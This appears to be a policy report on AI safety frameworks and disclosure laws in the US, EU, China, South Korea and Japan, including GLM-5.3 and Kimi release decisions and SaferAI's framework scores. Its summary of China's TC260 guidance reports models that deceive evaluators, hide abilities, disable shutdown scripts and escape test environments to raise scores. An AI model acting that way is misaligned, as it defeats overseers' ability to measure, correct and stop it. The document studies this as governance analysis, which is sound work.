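The study found a qualifying result for 31 of 857 releases (3.6 per cent). For nine of them (1.1 per cent of all releases), the result was available at or before launch. For the other 22, it was published after the model was released. The study found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The remaining 13 presumably came with a statement about safety that was too general to count.

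The total behind the 3.6 per cent figure includes research models, minor versions and models from 2021, when few developers anywhere published such results. SemiAnalysis gave no matching count for American companies, so the figure cannot show how much less Chinese companies disclose. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish system cards or similar reports for some major launches, but the same method would probably find no result for many of their smaller releases. SemiAnalysis also warned against using the figure to rank the nine companies by safety, because they name and divide their versions differently. It stressed that a missing result does not show that a company ran no test.

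In another respect the figure is generous, because it counts a test for toxic language the same as a test for help with biological weapons. Only the second kind of test could show that a model had crossed a capability threshold like those in American frameworks.

Concordia counted companies instead of releases, and found that five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety results with at least one release during a year. This finding and SemiAnalysis's figure of 3.6 per cent of releases can both be true. If ten companies each released twenty models in a year, and five of them published a safety result for one model apiece, half the companies would have reported something, but only five of the 200 releases, or 2.5 per cent, would have a result. The periods also differ, since SemiAnalysis went back to 2021.

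Concordia's figure is the better guide to whether Chinese companies are able and willing to publish any safety results, and half of them evidently are. The SemiAnalysis figure is more useful for judging whether a particular Chinese model comes with a published result, which it probably doesn't.

### How Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced a model called GLM-5.3 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws. Meanwhile, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia told Reuters that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory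 had previously cited safety publicly as a reason to delay an open release.

Z.ai had good reason to be cautious, because GLM-5.3 was much better than GLM-5.2 at attacking software. On ExploitGym, a test of 869 tasks in attacking software flaws, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 105 within a nominal two hours, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. Both models have the same base, so the whole improvement came from post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wrote that cyber capability had "developed faster than we expected", although Axios reports that the company had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Later tests by Anthropic, which Willison quotes on his weblog, confirmed an advance over GLM-5.2.

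ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.ai screened risky requests, monitored what the model was doing, and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Only the refusal training stays with the weights after release, and Z.ai acknowledged that it would then lose control over how people modified or used the model.

The delay probably helped defenders more than it improved the safeguards. Z.ai opened a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, and offered to scan other projects' code for bugs. If maintainers fixed a flaw before the weights were released, attackers could not use GLM-5.3 to exploit it on systems that had installed the fix.

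Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 on 25 August, three days before the deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The licence added one restriction, which requires companies with annual revenue above 10 billion dollars to pass a security review by Z.ai before selling access to the model. This affects the biggest cloud providers but not a small criminal group with its own hardware. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, came without that condition. By 2 September people had downloaded it 441,348 times, compared with 94,403 for the full model.

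Z.ai disclosed more about cyber risk than it had before. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, said the company had reported no cyber results of its own for GLM-5.2. The new card includes several cyber scores and describes in detail how Z.ai obtained them, including the speeds it used to adjust each model's time limit. But the card does not describe the safety testing that caused the delay. Outsiders do not know what Z.ai tested in those eleven days, what it found, or whether any finding could have led it to keep the weights private.

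Z.ai also named a release date before it had finished testing. Under a safety framework, the length of a delay would normally depend on the results, as it did for the fictional Heron. Z.ai may have had such a rule internally and been ready to extend the two-week delay. If so, publishing the rule would have had little downside, and competitors would have learned far more from it than from the delay.

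### Moonshot's filtering and ByteDance's new department

Government testers found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 model did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, TechInformed reported. For the next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to address cyber misuse by removing dangerous cyber material from the training data. A user who downloads the weights cannot simply switch off this protection, as they could a filter on requests.

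Moonshot published the results, which were discouraging. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that removing the data lowered the model's cyber capability by 9.5 percentage points. Even so, the model scored 81 on Moonshot's internal cyber benchmark, compared with 33 for its predecessor. Moonshot concluded that better coding data in general had made the model better at cyber tasks. Artificial Analysis gave the model the highest cyber score of any open-weight model and noted that, unlike Alibaba's Qwen models, it refused no questions on safety grounds.

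Moonshot released the weights on 5 November 2026 anyway. It argued that the model did not extend what AI could do in cybersecurity, since Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored three points higher on a key benchmark. It also argued that an open release would give more people the means to defend themselves. The defensive benefit is real, but the comparison with Mythos 5 is weak because Anthropic can still cut off users of that closed model. A developer that releases any model that falls slightly short of the best closed one will release more dangerous models every year without ever setting a limit on acceptable danger.

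Moonshot's figures are still useful to other developers. In a joint report that September, Z.ai and Concordia had suggested data filtering as a possible response to the misuse of open models. Colville concludes from the Kimi result that while general coding ability keeps improving, filtering slows the growth of cyber capability but does not stop it.

Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that ByteDance had a new safety department. Such a department could give safety staff more influence over releases, as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is supposed to do. But outsiders cannot judge whether it does without knowing when it must review a model and whether it can stop a launch. At the World Internet Conference in early November, a DeepSeek researcher said that open release could amplify safety problems and that the company was exploring whether to restrict some of its models' capabilities.

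### Why Chinese developers do not publish frameworks

Analysts have offered several explanations, and the most convincing concern whom Chinese companies have to satisfy. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that the country's frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. A company with that attitude has little reason to publish a safety framework, because Chinese regulators do not ask for one.

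Regulators do require a lot of private testing. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, describes a "battery of testing" that companies must run and submit, which takes many hours of staff time. Companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China must complete some of the security assessments and filings before launch, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Private filing helps explain why so few results are public, because a company that has already satisfied the authorities gains little by publishing them. The filings probably don't contain unpublished equivalents of a safety framework, since Sheehan says that companies spend the overwhelming majority of this effort on content, such as political speech and social issues.

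The state-linked testing programme gives Chinese developers little reason to publish either. CAICT has tested Chinese models for safety since 2024 and invited companies to register again in 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. But it mostly keeps the companies' names out of the results, a practice that ChinAI's *Abandoned?* also noted in an earlier round. This makes it hard for a developer to win customers with a good result and spares it embarrassment over a bad one. American companies compete for customers and staff who read system cards. If Chinese buyers showed a similar interest, Chinese developers would have a commercial reason to publish, whatever regulators required.

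Scarce computing power is a weaker explanation. Several people told the Asia Society that American export controls leave Chinese laboratories with fewer resources for testing. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply only 16,000. A company that short of computing power may well cut back on evaluations that need a lot of it, but writing down what it would do about a bad result takes almost none. Z.ai also had enough to run GLM-5.3 through 1,507 tasks on one cyber benchmark and 869 on another, and both are in effect dangerous-capability tests. Cohere and Naver published frameworks even though they are not among the leading developers.

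Some observers suspect that Chinese developers worry less about losing control of AI. China's top leaders had said little to contradict them until July 2026, when President Xi Jinping spoke of "loss of control" over AI, his first known mention of it as a risk specific to the technology. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* cautions that he may not have meant what AI safety researchers mean by the term. Chinese researchers do study the problem. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, drawing on Concordia's database, reports that Chinese output on AI safety grew from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 by mid-2026. The authorities' latest guidance also lists models that deceive their evaluators among the risks. If companies are less concerned than the researchers and officials around them, that may explain why they have set no thresholds for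 loss of control, but it would not explain why they have set none for cyberattacks, a danger that Z.ai and Moonshot have both acknowledged.

The commitment to open weights probably matters more. Chinese companies have won trust by publishing their weights and designs, and have accepted lower revenue in return for global adoption, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* estimates that roughly 70 per cent of derivative models on Hugging Face are built on Chinese base models. A serious safety framework would have to specify some result that would require a company to keep a model's weights private, and a company whose business depends on releasing weights has a reason to avoid specifying one. Meta combined a framework with open releases, but it could rely on its advertising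 business if it had to withhold a model.

Open weights have also become a matter of national policy. Premier Li Qiang praised open source at the World Internet Conference, no more than three days before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. A developer that announced strict conditions for withholding its weights would be acting against that policy and its own commercial interest. Trivium's Kendra Schaefer thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's mind about open releases. She expects, judging by how the authorities handled COVID-19, that they would then restrict the models without sharing what had happened.

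## Where publication is required by law and where it is voluntary

California has required its largest developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. The European Union's rules lead developers to write a similar document, but they send the full version to a regulator, and the public may see only a summary or nothing. China's regulators require tests and filings but do not ask developers to publish safety frameworks. South Korea requires risk management but not publication, and Japan requires neither.

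The count of twelve publishers does not distinguish companies that chose to publish from those that would otherwise have faced a fine. It also excludes any company that gave a complete framework to an official but posted nothing on its website.

### California

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Only "large" developers, whose revenue combined with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must publish a framework. Developers below that revenue threshold must still publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents.

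The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company. It must address catastrophic risk, defined as a risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than a billion dollars of damage. The model might do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping control.

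Legislators required developers to publish frameworks but left the content to them. A developer must explain how it defines its thresholds, but it can set them wherever it likes, and none of the ten topics requires it to stop when a model crosses one. In their findings, the legislators observed that publishing frameworks was already an industry practice among the major developers, but that reporting across the industry was inconsistent and insufficient.

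The law requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, and the state attorney general can seek up to one million dollars for each violation. A watchdog group has accused OpenAI of such a violation. The same maximum applies if a developer fails to publish a framework, fails to report a serious incident or makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. One million dollars is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the law's revenue test, and is trivial for Google.

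Enforcement gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because the attorney general has little to enforce if a company promises only to consider suitable measures, rather than to pause whenever a test score passes 60 per cent. A developer may also rewrite its framework as often as it likes if it publishes each material change and its justification within 30 days. It can therefore lawfully withdraw a promise, but rivals abroad will at least know which promises still stand.

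Some of the most useful information goes to the state but not to the public. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, although officials may pass incident reports to the federal government. From 2027 the state will publish an annual digest of incidents without company names. The confidentiality of the summaries matters to foreign governments because a developer's most capable model is often one it has not yet released.

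SB 53 lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or American national security, if they describe what sort of material they removed and why. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and its requirements do not apply where they strictly conflict with a federal contract. Chinese officials could therefore read every framework published under the law and learn nothing about how the developers handle risk in military projects.

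### New York and Illinois

New York copied most of California's design. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of its law on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same tests of computing power and revenue and the same ten topics. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks required by the two states as identical, but the wording differs in one respect. California requires developers to describe how they "approach" each topic, while New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" it. A vague framework that satisfies California could fall short in New York if the attorney general there enforces this difference.

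New York's maximum penalty is one million dollars for a first violation and three million for each later one. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. They must also file a disclosure statement that names their main owners and contacts, and renew it every two years. A large developer without a current statement may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

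A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive the confidential reports and may share them with "other governmental entities" at its discretion. California's law lists the state and federal bodies that may receive incident reports, but New York's has no such list. On its face, the New York wording would allow the office to share a report with a foreign regulator, though this was probably not the drafters' main purpose.

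Illinois will require developers to publish a framework a year later than New York. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's opposition to state AI laws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Senate-passed text of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) requires developers to file disclosure statements from 1 January 2027, and to publish a framework and hire an auditor from 1 January 2028. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) confirms the 2028 date for the enacted law.

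The audit requirement is the main advance over the other two states' laws. Each year an independent firm with no financial interest in the developer will check whether the company has complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and reporting. The firm can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the firm's report within 30 days of receiving it. Outsiders will then not have to rely only on the developer's word that it follows its framework. The auditor will not have to judge whether the framework's thresholds are sensible, so a company with lax thresholds could still pass.

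A federal statute could override all three laws and remove the duty to publish in every state at once. SB 53 expressly yields to any federal law that pre-empts it. Other governments can rely on compulsory publication in the United States for now, but it would be unwise to assume that the duty will last for the life of an agreement.

### Whether the state laws reach foreign developers

California's law has no territorial clause and defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a sufficiently large model, wherever that happened. New York's law covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated "in whole or in part" in the state. Deploying a model means making it available to others for use, modification or copying, which describes an open-weight release well. On a plain reading, the law covers a Chinese or French company that lets New Yorkers download a large enough model.

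It is harder to establish whether a developer meets the law's size tests. Alibaba and Xiaomi easily exceed the revenue threshold, but outsiders often cannot tell whether a particular model took more than 10^26 operations to train. Smaller developers such as Moonshot could fall below the revenue threshold however large their models are. California has told its Department of Technology to consider, in recommendations due by 1 January 2027, whether outsiders can verify which developers the law covers.

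SB 53 is also harder to enforce against companies without customers or offices in California. A company that only uploads model weights from Hangzhou may never pay a fine. By early December 2026, eleven months after the law took effect, no leading Chinese developer was known to have published a framework in response. The law may not apply to these companies, or they may have judged that California would not pursue them.

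### Which American frameworks are now partly legal compliance

At least part of what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published is a response to law. The clearest cases are Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the companies wrote for regulators. The other three companies also expanded their published frameworks as the legal deadlines approached.

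The position of the other four American publishers is less certain. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia easily pass the revenue test, so their position depends on whether any of their own models passes the computing test. Magic is a small company, so its policy is almost certainly still voluntary.

Anthropic and OpenAI have kept their older frameworks beside the new ones, which raises the question of whether the older ones are legally binding. SB 53 penalises a developer that breaks "its own frontier AI framework", which it defines broadly as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. OpenAI's older document, the Preparedness Framework, fits that definition. OpenAI could argue that the penalty applies only to its compliance document and that the Preparedness Framework remains a voluntary promise. Even if a court accepted that argument, the ban on misleading statements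 about catastrophic risk would still cover what OpenAI says about the Preparedness Framework.

Ten of the twelve publishers had a framework in force by March 2025, six months before California's governor signed SB 53, so they first published without any American law requiring it. Since January 2026, taking a framework down could be illegal for a large American developer, so keeping one online gives other countries much less evidence of the company's goodwill than it did before.

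### Washington's voluntary arrangements

The federal government has no equivalent of SB 53, and under its agreements developers have mostly given information to officials. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's CAISI test new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). An executive order of 2 June called for a wider voluntary review system. Nolan (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026) reports that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia agreed to the terms at the White House in early August, but that the administration did not publish the terms.

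Both the promise and its results are confidential in this case. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, sent President Trump a coalition letter on 9 September urging him to publish the terms. A foreign government cannot tell from the public record what the companies must hand over, or what would happen if a reviewer found a dangerous capability. There are sound reasons to keep the test results secret, especially for cyberattacks, but those reasons apply less clearly to the rules of the review.

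The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, is public but leaves the details to the companies. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI in general.) Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump. Under the accord, each company is to have four layers of control, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes:

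- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour in training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes problems

The safety accord that Trump and six AI companies signed is not legally binding. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the document names no common auditor or single testing method. The signatories may agree on common standards later, since they promised to meet regularly for that purpose.

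The administration met representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, xAI's parent company, on 3 December to set deadlines. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By then it is also to announce a process for controls that monitor its models' alignment, including whether they enter technical systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards must be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by that date to review compliance.

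Apart from that announcement, the milestones do not require the companies to publish anything, including their auditors' findings. The accord also does not increase the number of companies that publish frameworks, because all six signatories already did. It could still improve the evidence behind those frameworks if the auditors' conclusions become public, and it would bring outside checks a year before Illinois requires them.

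### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their risks, protect them against theft, and report serious incidents. The Act applies to models on the European market wherever the provider is based. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, compared with one million dollars in California.

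The Act does not specify exactly how providers must meet these duties. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) offers a voluntary way to show compliance, and its Safety and Security chapter covers the models with systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that does not sign the code must show by other means that it complies with the Act. The code therefore has more force than an ordinary pledge, because the duties apply even to companies that refuse to sign.

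Signatories of the safety chapter commit to writing a Safety and Security Framework. According to the text reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), the framework must describe and justify the company's risk tiers, its criteria for accepting or rejecting a risk, and the safeguards it would need at each tier. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far, and say whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed. SB 53 does not require these last two items, which would be useful to a foreign government trying to anticipate a rival's next step.

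However, signatories to the code send this information to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A signatory must give the office unredacted access to its framework within five business days of approving it internally. It must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and it may remove commercially sensitive material. It need not publish one if all its models are "similarly safe or safer" than reference models whose risks are already considered acceptable.

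The Commission's list, as it stood in September 2026, has 21 companies that signed the whole code.

| Position on the code | Publishers of a safety framework | Others mentioned in earlier sections |
|---|---|---|
| Signed all of it | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Mistral, IBM, Black Forest Labs, Domyn |
| Signed only the safety chapter | xAI | none |
| Not on the list | Meta, Nvidia, Magic, Naver, G42 | Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Xiaomi |

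Seven of the twelve publishers and five of the eleven leading developers have accepted the code's safety chapter. Signing the code is evidently a poor guide to whether a company will publish a framework. Meta has a public framework but refused to sign the code because it considered it too restrictive, TechInformed reported. Mistral signed the whole code but has not published a framework.

No leading Chinese developer is on the list, but the Act can still apply to their models. It exempts providers of open-weight models from some documentation requirements, unless the model poses systemic risk. A Chinese company that offers in Europe an open-weight model posing systemic risk would need to show the AI Office in some other way that it complies, and it could do so without telling the public.

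### What Mistral may have filed

The code may explain why Mistral has not published a framework for Large 4. If Large 4 is a model with systemic risk, Mistral should have approved a framework at least two weeks before placing it on the European market. Counting from the opening of the preview on 6 October 2026, Mistral should have approved the framework by 22 September and sent it to the AI Office by 29 September. The office may therefore have a complete framework that has not been seen by anyone outside the office and Mistral.

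Mistral may instead believe that none of its models poses systemic risk, in which case the code would not oblige it to write a framework. The Commission allows companies without such models to sign the safety chapter anyway. But such a view of its models is hard to reconcile with Large 4, which Mistral advertised as having frontier performance and which probably took more than 10^25 operations to train. It's also possible that Mistral has missed its obligations, but there is no public evidence of that, and the company says it complies with the Act. A confidential filing seems the most likely explanation.

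A filing would improve Mistral's standing with European regulators but would not fulfill its promise at Seoul to publish its framework. There is also a good argument that the code itself calls for publication in Mistral's case. Once a company releases a model's weights, the businesses and governments that deal with the model's users are best placed to limit misuse, and they can't act on a framework they haven't seen. Mistral could reply that its usage guidance and system cards give them what they need.

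IBM, another Seoul signatory without a published framework, has also signed the European code. If it has a model with systemic risk, it too may have filed a framework privately. So two of the eight Seoul signatories without a published framework could have one on file in Brussels. The other six are not on the Commission's list.

### China

China's main binding rules for chatbots and similar products are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, which excludes research that is not offered to the public there. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. It must also explain its training data and methods to inspectors on request. The Cyberspace Administration publishes the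 names of registered services, but the assessments remain confidential.

Penalties for breaking the Chinese measures come mostly from other laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws do not apply, regulators can issue a warning, order corrections and suspend the service. Suspending a consumer product may hurt its developer more than a Californian fine would. The authorities can also have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules. The measures therefore give Beijing strong control over who may serve Chinese users, but they are not aimed at catastrophic risk. They also apply to public services, so a developer can publish a model's weights without the filing required for a chatbot built on them.

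The official guidance goes much further on severe risks. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which the national standards committee TC260 drafted under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration, warns of models that deceive evaluators, hide their true abilities or refuse users' instructions. It cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, and of others that broke out of test environments and entered real systems to improve their scores. The preface also says that AI shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and raises the question of whether it could develop beyond humans' ability to predict and control it.

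TC260 also identifies weaknesses in both closed and open-weight models. It criticises closed models because one company designs their safety mechanisms, under rules that outsiders struggle to audit. It accepts that users can remove or bypass the safeguards of open models, and that developers can't then repair every copy. A Chinese developer could cite either criticism as official support for publishing a safety framework.

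The document is guidance, and its stated aim is to build consensus on good practice. It has no penalties and does not require companies to say when they would withhold a model. Chinese officials have described the danger of deceptive and self-improving models in some detail, but they do not make developers say what they will do about it. California requires developers to state their plans but leaves them to work out the details of the danger. China has turned recommendations into rules before, so the guidance may indicate what regulators will later require.

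### South Korea, Japan and the G7 scheme

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, imposes safety duties on operators of AI systems that were trained with at least 10^26 operations and meet further criteria set by the government. These operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and maintain arrangements for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. They must report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT but have no general duty to publish a framework, so Naver's published framework remains voluntary.

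The Korean law applies to conduct abroad that affects the country's market or users, and larger foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a representative there. This gives the ministry someone to contact, whereas California has no such contact for a developer with no presence in the state. But the maximum fine for an operator that ignores an order to correct a breach is only 30 million won (roughly 20,000 dollars), and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

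Japan chose an even lighter approach. Under its AI Promotion Act of 2025, businesses are expected to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate harmful uses and give advice. The Act imposes no fines and does not require companies to write a safety framework, so a company such as Sakana AI breaks no rule by publishing none. The government can still publicise its findings, and Japanese companies may take official advice seriously even without the threat of a penalty.

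Japan has done more through the G7. Its 2023 presidency produced the Hiroshima Process, which includes a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, has run a voluntary reporting scheme based on that code. Organisations answer a common questionnaire about how they find and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers.

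Twenty organisations took part in the first round. The American participants included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. An unusually large number were Japanese, including Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank. Canada's Telus and Israel's AI21 Labs also reported. No Chinese developer took part, and neither did Mistral.

The scheme covers companies that are not among the twelve framework publishers, including AI21 and all the Japanese participants. Because participants answer a common questionnaire, their answers are also easier to compare than frameworks, which are each organized differently. But a participant can describe its practices without setting a capability threshold or promising to act on one, so its report cannot substitute for a safety framework.

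### Two distinctions behind the count

The number of published frameworks combines voluntary documents with compulsory ones. Naver, G42 and Magic appear to have published by choice. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI began by choice, but California law now requires them to publish. The count also leaves out confidential disclosure, whether the law requires it, as in China and South Korea, or the companies agreed to it, as in the American federal reviews.

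Disclosure about the fictional Heron, which its developer released after rebuilding a failed filter, would vary considerably by jurisdiction. Under SB 53, a large developer would have to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results at release. The public would probably learn that the final safeguards had passed, and might learn about the earlier failure. In Europe, the AI Office would receive a fuller report before the model reached the market, but the public might see only a high-level description. If Heron were a Chinese chatbot, regulators might have extensive information about its political answers and little about pathogens.

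Confidential disclosure can be more detailed and candid than a public document, and a regulator can ask follow-up questions. But it does little to build trust between rivals unless the regulator shares what it knows, because they cannot rely on documents they have never seen. This would apply to China if the files were held in Brussels, and to American companies if they were held in Beijing.

The European code sets one precedent for disclosure across borders. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have agreed to give a foreign regulator, the EU's AI Office, unredacted access to their frameworks, which is more than they have promised to show the American public. They agreed in return for an easier way to comply with a law that controls access to a large market. Chinese developers have made no comparable commitment to the AI Office, and no American developer is known to have made one to a Chinese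 regulator.

The table sets out the rules as of early December 2026.

| Rule and status | Who it covers | What they must write | Who sees it | Maximum penalty | Foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53: binding since January 2026 | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Safety framework; risk summary for each new model | Public, with redactions; reports on internal use go to the state | $1 million per violation | No territorial limit in the text; hard to enforce |
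| New York, RAISE Act: binding from 1 January 2027 | Same tests as California | Same topics, "in detail"; disclosure statement | Public, with redactions; some reports go to the state | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Yes, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| Illinois, SB 315: disclosure statement from 1 January 2027, framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Same tests as California | Safety framework; annual outside audit | Public, with redactions; some reports go to the state | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Yes, if they develop, deploy or operate a model in Illinois |
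| White House Accord: voluntary, first deadlines 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (xAI) | Internal standards and controls; no public framework | Mainly the company, its auditor and its board | None | No foreign signatories |
| EU, AI Act with code of practice: the Act is binding, the code voluntary | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Under the code, a framework and a report on each model | AI Office in full; public summary only if necessary | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, if the model is on the EU market |
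| China, Interim Measures: binding since August 2023 | Generative AI services for the public in mainland China | Security assessment and algorithm filing for services that could influence opinion | Regulators | Suspension of the service, plus penalties under other laws | Yes; authorities can block the service |
| China, AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0: guidance, September 2026 | Developers, service providers and users | Nothing compulsory | Not applicable | None | No binding reach |
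| South Korea, AI Basic Act: binding since January 2026 | Operators of systems at or above 10^26 operations that meet further criteria | Results of risk management | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won, after a grace period | Yes; larger ones need a local representative |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act: in force since 2025 | Businesses that develop or use AI | Nothing | Not applicable | None | No duty to disclose |
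| G7 Hiroshima reporting scheme: voluntary, since 2025 | Organisations that choose to take part | Answers to a common questionnaire | Public | None | Open to organisations in many countries |

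## What the published frameworks commit companies to, and whether they are kept

California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so the law's value depends on how much developers commit to. Most frameworks contain few commitments that an outsider could check. Companies describe sensible procedures but use words like "may" and "as appropriate" in the passages about delaying or withholding a model, which makes it hard to judge whether they have followed their frameworks. In one of the clearest known breaches, xAI failed to publish test results that it had promised.

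### How the twelve frameworks score

Lily Stelling and five colleagues at SaferAI made the most detailed comparison of the texts in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 and revised in March 2026. They scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four subjects, each worth a quarter of the total: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, what safeguards it applies ("treatment"), and how it organises its decisions ("governance"). A framework scores zero on a criterion it never mentions and 100 per cent on one it meets to the highest standard. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

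| Developer | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
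| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Best of all twelve combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

The last row shows a hypothetical framework, for which Stelling and colleagues took the best score any of the twelve companies earned on each criterion and combined these scores using the usual weights. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. This figure is probably a little too high, because taking the highest of twelve marks on each criterion tends to select marks that the assessors set too high.

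Companies would improve most on governance by copying one another. G42 has a standing committee on frontier AI risk, OpenAI has its Safety Advisory Group, and Nvidia has promised regular safety drills. Any company could do the same without new research. Analysis is harder, and even the imaginary framework scores only 39 per cent on it. No company says what probability of a disaster it would accept or sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attacks that may get past a filter.

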